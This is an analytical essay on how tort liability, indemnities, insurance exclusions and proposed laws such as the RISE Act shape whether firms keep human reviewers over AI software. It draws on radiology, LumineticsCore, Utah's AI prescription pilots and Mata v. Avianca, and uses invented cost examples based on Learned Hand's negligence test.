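# Whether liability rules push firms toward or away from keeping humans in the loop

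## Liability rules and a firm's choice to keep or remove a human

A clinic that uses software to read chest scans has to decide whether a doctor must examine and sign every reading before anyone acts on it. The doctor's time costs money. The software and the doctor will each miss some tumours, though not always the same ones. The clinic's decision depends partly on who may have to pay when a missed tumour harms a patient. If the clinic pays, it saves money every time the doctor catches an error. If the doctor's insurer or the company that sold the software pays, the clinic may decide differently even though the patient's risk is the same.

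Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm. Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, under which an injured person can claim money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, describe two purposes of the tort system: compensating victims and deterring injuries. Of the two, deterrence bears on how a firm staffs a process. Patients seldom get a say in who looks at their scans. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved. Liability gives the hospital a financial reason to count that patient's loss among its own costs.

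### Who pays under each rule

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A clinic is negligent if a patient is harmed because it kept using software that it knew misread scans from its scanner. Courts judge reasonable care by the standard of care, meaning the conduct they expect of a reasonable person or professional in the defendant's position. For a radiologist, that is roughly what a competent radiologist would have done with the same scan. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. If nearly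 every clinic has a doctor sign each scan, a clinic that stops will have to justify that choice if a patient is harmed and sues.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. A demolition company whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall may have to pay even if it took every precaution. In the United States, this rule covers unusual activities that stay highly risky even when people carry them out with care (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, 2024).

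Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product, such as a scanner that burns patients because of a faulty part. It is often strict, but for design defects it can closely resemble negligence. In California, once a plaintiff has shown that a design harmed them, the maker can avoid liability by proving that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Ramakrishnan finds that no US state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a "product", and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive applies strict product liability to software and AI systems, including software for diagnosis, as the law firm Matheson explains in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The UK's Law Commission proposed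 a similar change in October 2026, which is not yet law; The Legal 500 describes it in *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

Vicarious liability, which US lawyers call *respondeat superior*, makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. According to the textbook chapter *20.3 Negligence Torts*, from VCU Pressbooks, the law assumes that the employer controls the time, place and method of the work. If a salaried doctor carelessly signs off a wrong reading, the patient can recover damages from the hospital. An independent specialist who reads scans for a fee is usually liable for their own mistakes. The hospital may therefore owe all of the damages for the same careless sign-off, or very little, depending on the doctor's contract.

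An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay another's liability. For example, a software vendor might promise to reimburse a clinic for any award over a tumour that the software missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that contracts divide losses between the firm that deploys a system and the firm that provides it, without allocating anything to the person harmed. The patient can still bring the same claim against the clinic, which then has to collect from the vendor and may recover little if the vendor has gone bankrupt.

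### Approving, supervising and being there in name only

"Keeping a human" can mean several arrangements. A human in the loop, such as a doctor who signs each scan, must approve or can stop an automated system's decision before it takes effect. A supervisor only monitors the system as it acts and is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. *When Not to Automate* (2026), which proposes a procedure for deciding which tasks to hand to machines, makes much the same distinction between "AI assists, human decides" and "AI executes, human supervises".

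Airline pilots have long supervised automated systems. US rules require them to monitor the autopilot and override it if the flight becomes unsafe. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) report in *Liability for robots I* that airlines, not autopilot makers, generally pay when the system causes harm. Some supervisors do much less. Their companion paper, *Liability for robots II* (2021), uses "operator" for anyone from a person who directs the robot and can overrule it to one who does periodic maintenance and watches for warning messages.

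A human can be in the loop in name only. If a doctor signs two hundred readings an hour without opening the images, the software is in practice making the decisions. Even honest review varies in how much independent judgment goes into it. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of liability in health care, notes that it matters whether the doctor forms an opinion before or after seeing the software's result. Where a regulator requires a human signature, the firm must keep a human, but it may still have a lot of choice about whether that person actually reviews the work.

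American courts considered whether an owner must keep a person on hand long before diagnostic software existed. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave the barge without its attendant, the bargee. The barge, the *Anna C*, was at a Manhattan pier in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Its bargee went ashore at five one afternoon. At about two the next afternoon, men from a tug that was moving other barges adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines. The whole group of barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller punctured the *Anna C*'s hull. Tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

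Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. He refused to require that someone always be aboard, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", but held that it was fair to require a bargee aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

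Hand also separated the collision damage from the sinking damage, based on what the bargee could have done about each. The men handling the lines would have ignored any protest from the bargee, so Hand did not hold his absence against the owner for the collision. An attentive bargee could have called for help once the barge was leaking, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. In reviewing earlier cases, Hand mentioned another drifting barge whose bargee was aboard but asleep.

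### The firm's comparison

Economists have turned Hand's three letters into a general test of negligence, though Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test was somewhat different from the modern one. For the clinic, the useful version sets the cost of the doctor against the expected harm that the doctor *removes*, since some harm will happen either way. But that is a test for a court, which counts all the harm. A firm looking after its own money counts only the part it will have to pay. It keeps the human when

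w + s_h·p_h·D < s_a·p_a·D

Here w is the cost of review per decision and D is the size of the harm from an accident. The chance of an accident is p_h with the human and p_a with the machine alone. The share of the harm that the firm pays for is s_h with the human and s_a without. Galasso and Luo use the same structure in a simple model of innovation, in which a firm subtracts its expected liability from the profit a technology would bring. They add that a lawsuit takes up staff time and damages a firm's reputation even if the firm is fully insured. The share s should include these losses, and it falls when victims never sue.

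The human's presence can change the right-hand and left-hand sides through two different routes. Rearranging the inequality separates them. The firm keeps the human when w is less than

s_a·(p_a − p_h)·D + (s_a − s_h)·p_h·D

The first term is the safety effect, the change in the firm's expected liability that comes from a reviewer making accidents rarer or more frequent. It is positive if the doctor catches errors, zero if the doctor signs blindly, and negative if the doctor overrules the software mostly when the software is right. The other term is the shifting effect, the change that comes from the human's presence altering who pays for an accident. Both appear here as savings, so a positive figure favours keeping the human. (One could take the two steps in the opposite order, which would divide the total differently in some cases but leave the total alone.)

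Under California law, a human's presence in the loop can change who pays damages. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code forbids a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence of comparative fault, that is, argue that someone else should bear part of the blame and so part of the damages. For example, a clinic could argue that an outside doctor who signed the reading was partly at fault. That argument loses most of its value if the doctor is the clinic's employee, because the clinic is then vicariously liable for the doctor's fault.

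### An invented example

Suppose review costs $20 per scan and a harmful error costs $1 million. These figures and the error rates below are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose a clinic is liable for all harm from its scan-reading software, whether or not a doctor reviews the scans. The software alone causes harm in 1 scan in 10,000, and a doctor's review cuts that to 1 in 20,000. If each harm costs the clinic $1 million, its expected liability is $100 per scan without the doctor and $50 with the doctor. The review costs $20 per scan, so the clinic keeps the doctor because the total is $70 rather than $100.

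If the software improves until it causes harm in only 1 scan in 16,000 when working alone, while the rate with review stays at 1 in 20,000, the clinic's cost without the doctor drops to $62.50. Its cost with the doctor is still $70, so it removes the doctor. The review would still prevent some harm, but less than it costs. Guerra and colleagues build this tendency into their model by assuming that investment in safer robots makes human precautions less effective, because automation replaces human care more than it supplements it.

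In a third clinic the software is equally good, but the reviewer is an outside professional who bears 80% of the liability and catches no errors. The clinic pays $20 for the reviewer's signature and 20% of the $62.50 liability, or $12.50, for a total of $32.50. Without the reviewer it would pay the full $62.50, so it keeps the reviewer even though the review doesn't reduce accidents.

The final example returns to the original software and the doctor who halves the accident rate, but the vendor now promises to cover any liability from *unreviewed* readings. The clinic still pays $70 if it keeps the doctor, but pays nothing if it doesn't. It therefore removes the doctor, which doubles the number of harmed patients.

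| Invented case | Cost with human | Cost without | Safety effect | Shifting effect | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review halves accidents, firm pays all | $70 | $100 | $50 | $0 | Keep |
| Better machine, firm pays all | $70 | $62.50 | $12.50 | $0 | Remove |
| Outside professional bears 80%, adds no safety | $32.50 | $62.50 | $0 | $50 | Keep |
| Vendor covers unreviewed decisions | $70 | $0 | $0 | −$50 | Remove |

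The safety effect in the last row is zero because the firm pays for no accidents and so saves nothing when the doctor prevents one.

A firm also chooses what kind of review to buy. Take the original software again, with its 1 error in 10,000, and an outside professional who bears 80% of the liability. A proper review at $20 halves the accidents and costs the clinic $30 in all. Suppose a signature without a look at the scan costs $2 and prevents nothing. That costs the clinic $22, so it buys the signature, even though spending another $18 would avert $50 of expected harm. If the clinic bore the full liability, the empty signature would cost it $102 and the proper review $70. Counting the humans in a process therefore tells an outsider rather little about the effect of a liability rule on safety. (The effort that a reviewer puts in may depend on the reviewer's own liability too, which the example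 ignores.)

The example also treats the firm's share as fixed. That is a fair approximation under strict liability, but under negligence the share depends on whether the firm keeps the human. In the first case, removing the doctor saves $20 and adds $50 of expected harm, so a court applying Hand's test would find the clinic careless and make it pay. If the clinic keeps the doctor and everyone takes proper care, it owes nothing and spends only the $20. With the better software, removing the doctor saves $20 and adds only $12.50 of expected harm, so a court would not find the removal careless and the clinic would owe nothing. The clinic makes the same choice in each case as it would under strict liability, but injured patients bear the losses from the remaining accidents.

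That result depends on the court knowing the error rates. In practice, courts rely on custom and expert opinion, and either can lag behind the technology. A court might find a firm negligent for removing the doctor even though the software has become good enough to work alone, or it might accept a doctor's signature as reasonable care without asking how much review went into it.

These cases suggest three views of how liability affects automation. The first is that liability preserves human review, because a firm that pays for its errors will pay people to catch them. The clinic where the doctor halves the accidents fits this view, and radiology is the usual real example. The second is that liability rewards full automation. This fits both the clinic with the better software and the clinic with the vendor's indemnity, although patients do much worse in the latter. The same issue arises when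 carmakers accept liability while a Level 3 system is driving, when the driver may look away but must take over if asked. The third is that liability keeps a person in the loop mainly to take the blame, as with the outside professional who catches nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar imbalance in current law, in which the human who approves the last step faces liability but the designer of the component that caused the error does not.

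## The view that liability keeps human reviewers in place

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. American hospitals have kept hiring them, and radiology is now the main evidence for the view that liability protects human review. Deena Mousa reports in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Hospitals also had plenty of software available, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared over 700 radiology models. Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, counted 253 new approvals in one recent year, whereas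 only 25 such products were on the US market in 2016.

Mousa offers three explanations for why software has not replaced radiologists. The software does worse in hospitals than in tests, radiologists spend much of their time on other work, and regulators and malpractice insurers are reluctant to let software read scans alone. The liability view builds on the insurers' reluctance. A hospital that lets software sign its reports takes on a risk that its insurer may refuse to cover and that the software's maker has usually disclaimed. If a radiologist signs them, the hospital has a policy written for radiologists' mistakes. On this account, a hospital could sensibly keep the radiologist even if the software were a little more accurate.

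### The FDA's two lanes

The FDA classifies imaging software as assistive or autonomous. Assistive tools, which include triage programs that move urgent scans up the queue, require a licensed physician to read the scan and sign the chart, while autonomous tools do not. Makers of both must show that their software performs as well as tools already on the market, but makers of autonomous tools must also show that it will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or lies outside its competence. According to Works in Progress, the requirements are stricter for autonomous tools because, when no human reads the images, a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

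Very few medical AI products have taken the autonomous route. The assistive route is easier, and it also keeps a physician involved whom the patient can sue. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told the journal that software companies typically have little legal exposure in these cases, which leaves individual practitioners in hospitals "holding the bag".

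### What insurers will cover

Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and more than 38% of radiologists in a 2024 survey had been sued. Insurers know how to price the risk of such suits, but they worry that one faulty algorithm can harm many patients at once.

An invented example shows why this matters even when the software is no more dangerous on average. Suppose a group of radiologists harms an average of ten patients a year through unconnected mistakes. In about 97 years out of 100, the number will be between 4 and 17. Now suppose a program makes no ordinary mistakes but has a 1% chance each year of a hidden fault that harms 1,000 patients before anyone finds it. The average is again ten a year. At $1 million per patient, the radiologists' insurer pays around $10 million in a typical year, while the program's insurer probably pays nothing for decades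 and then owes $1 billion. The program's insurer can't spread the risk by covering more hospitals if they all run the same program. The clinic in the previous section compared average losses, so it would rate the two equally, but an insurer would see the program as the greater risk because it has to stay solvent in a year when the fault occurs.

Mousa reports that malpractice contracts now often include wording such as "Coverage applies solely to interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". She doesn't name an insurer that uses this sentence, so it is hard to tell how common it is. At least one malpractice insurer is less restrictive. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company says in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that her company has no exclusion for AI and would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. She says other carriers are adding special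 terms for practices that rely heavily on AI. Her company's policy is only a partial counterexample, because she promises to defend physicians who use AI and does not extend that promise to software working without a physician.

Mousa also cites the insurer Berkley's "Absolute AI Exclusion", but it is a poor example for the argument. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley wrote it for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. It removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Under that wording, a firm loses its cover whether or not a person checked the output, so the exclusion gives it a reason to avoid AI altogether but not to add a reviewer.

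General business insurance is much the same. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI, meaning software that produces content such as text and images. Fenwick, a law firm, says the exclusion is added to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against outsiders' claims for injury and damage. The form is optional, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), but insurers rely so heavily on the Office's forms that the exclusion may spread widely. It applies to loss "arising out of" generative AI. Courts read that phrase as requiring only some causal connection, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). Having a manager approve the AI's text before it goes out would not obviously break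 that connection.

Other exclusions do depend on whether the AI acts autonomously. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports that insurers have been adding exclusions for "autonomous decision-making systems" to cyber, professional and general liability policies. A firm might avoid these exclusions by having a person approve each decision, so they are much better evidence for the liability view than Berkley's.

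The effect of these exclusions is uncertain. An article from Bloomberg Government argues that courts must read exclusions narrowly and won't enforce one that would eliminate all of a policy's coverage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, and the start-up Armilla, with Lloyd's, already sells dedicated AI cover. Keeping a human reviewer also doesn't guarantee cover. The insurance broker EPIC (2026) describes a hospital that discharges a patient too early, based partly on a flawed algorithm's advice and partly on a clinician's judgment. The claim may be too technical for the malpractice policy and too clinical for the technology policy.

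An insurer that asks only for a licensed physician's sign-off gets a familiar defendant, but it may still be exposed to the large simultaneous loss it was trying to avoid. A hidden fault in the software should soon show up as a run of disagreements if radiologists form their own view of each scan, but it will reach patients if they defer to the software. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts and a new group read the same films without them. Doctors with the prompts found barely half of the cancers, compared with 68% for doctors without them. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer.

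### Why software makers want a signature too

*Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, by Rishi Seth, reports that vendors of radiology software explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. Seth is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells such software, so he has an interest in software that assists radiologists rather than replacing them, but he is also well placed to know how vendors write their contracts.

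A rule of product liability gives makers a further reason to want a doctor between their product and the patient. Manufacturers must ordinarily warn users about a product's dangers, but for prescription drugs and many medical devices, most American states let the maker warn the physician instead. This is the learned intermediary doctrine, named after a phrase in a 1966 federal appeals case, *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*. Courts reason that the physician knows both the product and the patient and can decide what the patient needs to hear. Suppose a company tells radiologists that its software often misses small nodules near the heart, and a radiologist relies on it there anyway. The patient can sue the radiologist for negligence, but will probably lose a claim that the company should have warned the patient directly.

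If the clinic removes the radiologist, the company no longer has anyone to warn in the patient's place. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, a maker must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that no health-care provider will be in a position to reduce the risk. The usual example is mass vaccination, where nobody weighs the risk for each patient. A program that reads scans without a radiologist seems similar.

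The doctrine protects makers less than this may suggest. It covers only warnings, so a patient can still claim that the design was defective. A vague warning to the doctor doesn't satisfy the maker's duty to warn. Ramakrishnan also found that it is still unsettled whether software counts as a product, so some makers may never face the failure-to-warn claim that the doctrine would defeat.

### The RISE Act

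The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would go much further. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it on 12 June 2025. It would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for errors in its product when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The bill defines a learned professional as a person with specialised knowledge, a licence and a duty of care to clients, who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools".

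To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The model card describes the product's training data, test results and limitations, and the specification contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known failure modes. It has 30 days to update all these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure, and it loses its immunity if a missed update causes harm. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and patients could still sue for fraud under state law.

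The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that, under her AI bill, physicians, attorneys and other professionals would keep the legal duty to verify an AI system's outputs and stand behind their advice.

A developer would then have an obvious reason to sell only to licensed professionals, since sales to anyone else would carry the ordinary risk of being sued. The clinic, however, could have a reason to use the software without a doctor. At present, a clinic that pays an injured patient can try to recover part of the money from the software company. Under the bill, it might keep that chance only where no professional had used the software. The developer's preference would probably prevail, because it can refuse to license the product for unsupervised use.

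The bill's definition of a professional could also affect the quality of review. A doctor who signs without opening the images is arguably not exercising independent judgment. If courts read the definition that way, the developer could lose its immunity because the doctor was inattentive, so it would have some reason to design software that makes doctors look at the images.

None of this is law. Congress did not vote to enact the bill before its proposed effective date of 1 December 2025, and in June 2026 PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, still listed it with the Senate commerce committee. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

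### Lawyers who file unchecked text

Lawyers must also answer for what software writes for them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate, but did not object to their using AI tools. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. Judges have since punished many other lawyers for similar filings.

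Court sanctions are not tort liability, though people often cite these cases as evidence that liability keeps humans in the loop. A judge imposes sanctions to protect the court's own process and doesn't need an injured client to bring a claim. The lawyers in *Mata* paid the court, not a victim. A client who lost a case over invented citations would have to sue separately for malpractice and prove the loss. Because sanctions punish the failure to check even when it does no damage, they encourage real review more directly than malpractice suits, which come only after harm. The cases also show that a signature alone guarantees little, since a lawyer was in the loop and signed in each one.

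### An eye test that no doctor reads

If liability keeps doctors in place, they should no longer be needed once someone else agrees to pay for the software's mistakes. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is close to a direct test of this. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns a result without a physician reading the images. The FDA has cleared this use only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The software needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and if glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil them, it must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

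The maker, Digital Diagnostics, provides a product liability policy and an indemnity. If the clinic has followed the FDA label, the company reimburses it for damages traceable to the software's misclassification. The hypothetical vendor in the previous section similarly covered unreviewed readings, and in both cases the result is that no doctor reads the image.

The case supports part of the liability view. It suggests that clinics care who pays for mistakes, and that a maker has to address this before it can sell a product that works alone. But it also shows that liability need not preserve human review, because a contract can shift the cost to a company willing to bear it. Since the indemnity depends on following the label, the clinic still needs someone to check the patient's history and take decent photographs, but that person never judges whether the retina is diseased.

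Digital Diagnostics could make this promise because the task is narrow. The program answers one question about one disease, and it rejects the images it would be most likely to misread. People with diabetes are also supposed to have their eyes checked regularly, so a later test may catch an early case that the software missed. A company that promised to cover every possible finding on a chest CT, including a clot that could kill the patient that night, would take on far larger and less predictable liability.

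### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah provides another test because it has suspended some licensing rules for an AI company while leaving liability in place. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026), but Utah lets officials waive some of its laws for companies with promising AI products. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using a chatbot in Utah to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The chatbot verifies the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and then recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends enforcement of certain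 licensing rules but preserves all legal remedies for anyone the AI harms.

Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it carries a malpractice policy covering the AI. It is unclear how much that policy would help a patient. The company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company is liable for mistakes as a signing doctor would be, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to rule on it.

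Even with this insurance, in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve each of the AI's renewals before it reached the pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement with the state requires this for the first 250 patients. Doctors would then review the next 1,000 patients' renewals retrospectively, and after that a monthly sample of 5–10%.

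The early results give the state some reason for caution. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the disputed recommendations, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Both 91% and 97% are below the standard that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set for another company, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion must exceed 98% agreement before its doctors can stop approving renewals in advance.

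In October 2026 a third company, Nolla Health, began offering *first-time* prescriptions for acne creams in Utah. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then spot-check at least 10% once a month. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In Doctronic's agreement, Utah similarly promises not to discipline a provider merely for being the "named prescriber" of a renewal, provided that he or she has no direct contact with the patient. The promise does not cover lawsuits. Once the early phases end, most of these prescriptions will carry the name of a clinician who has not reviewed them.

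### Licensing, payment and accuracy

One objection is that something other than liability keeps doctors in place. FDA rules are the clearest alternative explanation. A hospital that uses an assistive tool needs a physician's reading no matter who would pay for an error. Seth quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Seth reports that health system leaders who make such claims say regulations stand in the way. These leaders also answer for malpractice claims, so their complaints about regulation suggest that it is the larger obstacle, though an executive's public remark is weak evidence of what a hospital would do.

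Payment rules can also outweigh the evidence on safety. In 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, began paying for computer-aided reading of mammograms, and radiologists got $7 more per screening if they used it. By 2010 radiologists were using the software on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying the extra fee in 2018. LumineticsCore has benefited from payment rules as well as from its indemnity, because the standard US billing codes have included one for automated retinal reading since 2021. Its success therefore doesn't show what an indemnity would achieve alone.

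Poor accuracy is harder to treat as a rival explanation to liability. Among the models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. A hospital would want a doctor to catch such errors even if nobody could sue, to protect patients and its own reputation. But the errors also create liability, so poor accuracy makes the safety effect large for a hospital that pays for the harm.

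The staffing figures are weak evidence that liability keeps radiologists in place as reviewers. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as teaching, supervising scans and talking to colleagues. An ageing population also needs more scans. Issue Number One reports that emergency and primary care doctors order scans partly to protect themselves from suits. Liability therefore creates work for radiologists, but this doesn't show that it makes hospitals have them check software. Berkley's exclusion appeared in 2025 and the standard generative AI exclusion in 2026, too late to explain a decade of rising pay.

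The individual products are more informative:

| Product | Does a rule require a doctor's approval? | Who covers the software's errors? | Does a doctor approve each result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive radiology software | Yes, under its FDA clearance | Mostly the doctor, the hospital and their insurers | Yes |
| LumineticsCore | No, if the clinic follows the label | The maker, by indemnity | No |
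| Doctronic, October 2026 | Yes, in the first phase of its agreement | The company says its malpractice policy does | Yes |

In all three cases, a doctor approves the result where a rule requires it and not otherwise. Doctronic fits the liability view least well, because the company still uses doctors even though it reports having insurance. Three products are too few to settle the question, and the table doesn't include the most useful test, a product that may legally work without a doctor but has no one to pay for its errors. If clinics declined to use such a product without a doctor, liability would be the most likely reason. Regulation and liability also overlap as causes, because the FDA and insurers both fear a single fault that harms thousands of people.

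Doctronic may fill that gap when its first phase ends and the state no longer requires approval in advance. If the company or its insurer still has doctors approve renewals, that would be good evidence for the liability view. More such cases could come from the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe FDA-approved drugs where state law authorises them to, according to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Researchers could also compare states that cap malpractice damages with states that don't. The FDA's rules are the same in both, so if clinics use autonomous tools more readily where awards are smaller, federal regulation can't explain the difference.

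## The view that liability rewards removing the human

Malpractice law now keeps a radiologist's name on each scan, but it could later give hospitals a reason to stop employing the radiologist. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), expect this to happen once software clearly diagnoses better than people do. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, reaches a similar conclusion from corporate law, arguing that a company can escape liability for some wrongs if software commits them instead of an employee. In terms of the clinic's comparison, Froomkin and colleagues expect the safety effect to shrink until the doctor isn't worth the cost, while Diamantis describes a negative shifting effect, because employing a person makes the company easier to sue.

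### How a duty to use software could remove the doctor

Froomkin and colleagues begin with *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Learned Hand's shipping cases. Hand held that it was negligent to send a tugboat along the Atlantic coast without a working radio, which would have picked up storm warnings. Tugboat owners did not customarily carry radios, but Hand didn't accept that as an excuse, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

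American doctors used to be safer from this reasoning than tugboat owners, because courts usually accepted customary practice as a defence to malpractice. That protection has weakened, and by 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by reasonable care rather than by what most doctors do. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held that eye doctors should have given a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. No other court followed the decision directly, but courts began requiring X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology appeared. Diagnostic software could become a legal requirement even faster, because a clinic can send its scans to a program running elsewhere, and even a small clinic would struggle to argue that it couldn't get the equipment.

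The legal standard doesn't always follow the best evidence. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labour would halve deaths, cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. Later studies undermined those predictions, but malpractice verdicts continued. A hospital might likewise feel bound to use diagnostic software whose early results did not hold up.

So far the argument only gives firms a reason to add a machine. The tug's owner had to buy a radio but didn't have to dismiss the captain. The threat to the doctor arises when the doctor and the machine disagree. Froomkin and colleagues think that a doctor who overrides software with a better record takes a "terrible malpractice risk".

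Suppose, as an invented example, that a radiologist is 70% sure the software has misread a scan, and that a wrong reading will do $1 million of harm. She is liable for all of it if she wrongly overrides the software, but for only 10% if she wrongly follows it, because following it is standard practice. Her expected liability is therefore $300,000 if she overrides (30% of $1 million) and $70,000 if she follows (70% of $100,000). Following the software protects her, even though it more than doubles the patient's risk. She would have to be about 91% sure that the software was wrong before overriding it became cheaper for her. If she is an employee, the clinic faces the same sums through vicarious liability, and it pays for a review that rarely changes the result.

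Froomkin and colleagues may overstate this pressure. In their footnotes, they say that a doctor who acts on a ludicrous machine diagnosis would be negligent, and that a doctor who believes the machine is wrong has a duty to step in, so following the software does not fully protect a doctor from liability. The strength of the pressure depends on how harshly juries treat doctors who wrongly follow the software and doctors who wrongly override it, which researchers have tested with mock jurors.

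Hospitals also have a financial reason to remove the human. At first a hospital pays for both the software and the doctors who check it. To save money, it gives each doctor more scans to check, and the checking gets worse. Froomkin and colleagues see three ways this could end: the doctors rebel, their insurance premiums offset much of the savings, or the software becomes so reliable that hospitals and insurers force the doctors out. The third outcome would first require insurers to drop the exclusions that some insurers now write for autonomous decisions.

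The final step is a loss of knowledge. Medical students avoid a specialty with no jobs, so fewer people learn to read scans. Developers also train diagnostic software largely on the judgments of human doctors. If software makes nearly all the diagnoses, new medical records will show only how patients fared after treatment guided by the software. If the software consistently mistakes one disease for another, doctors will treat the wrong disease, and the records will contain no examples of the right diagnosis for a newer program to learn from. Froomkin and colleagues call this a diagnostic monoculture. The harm falls mostly on future patients, who would struggle to show that any one clinic's staffing decision caused it, so a clinic has little reason to consider it.

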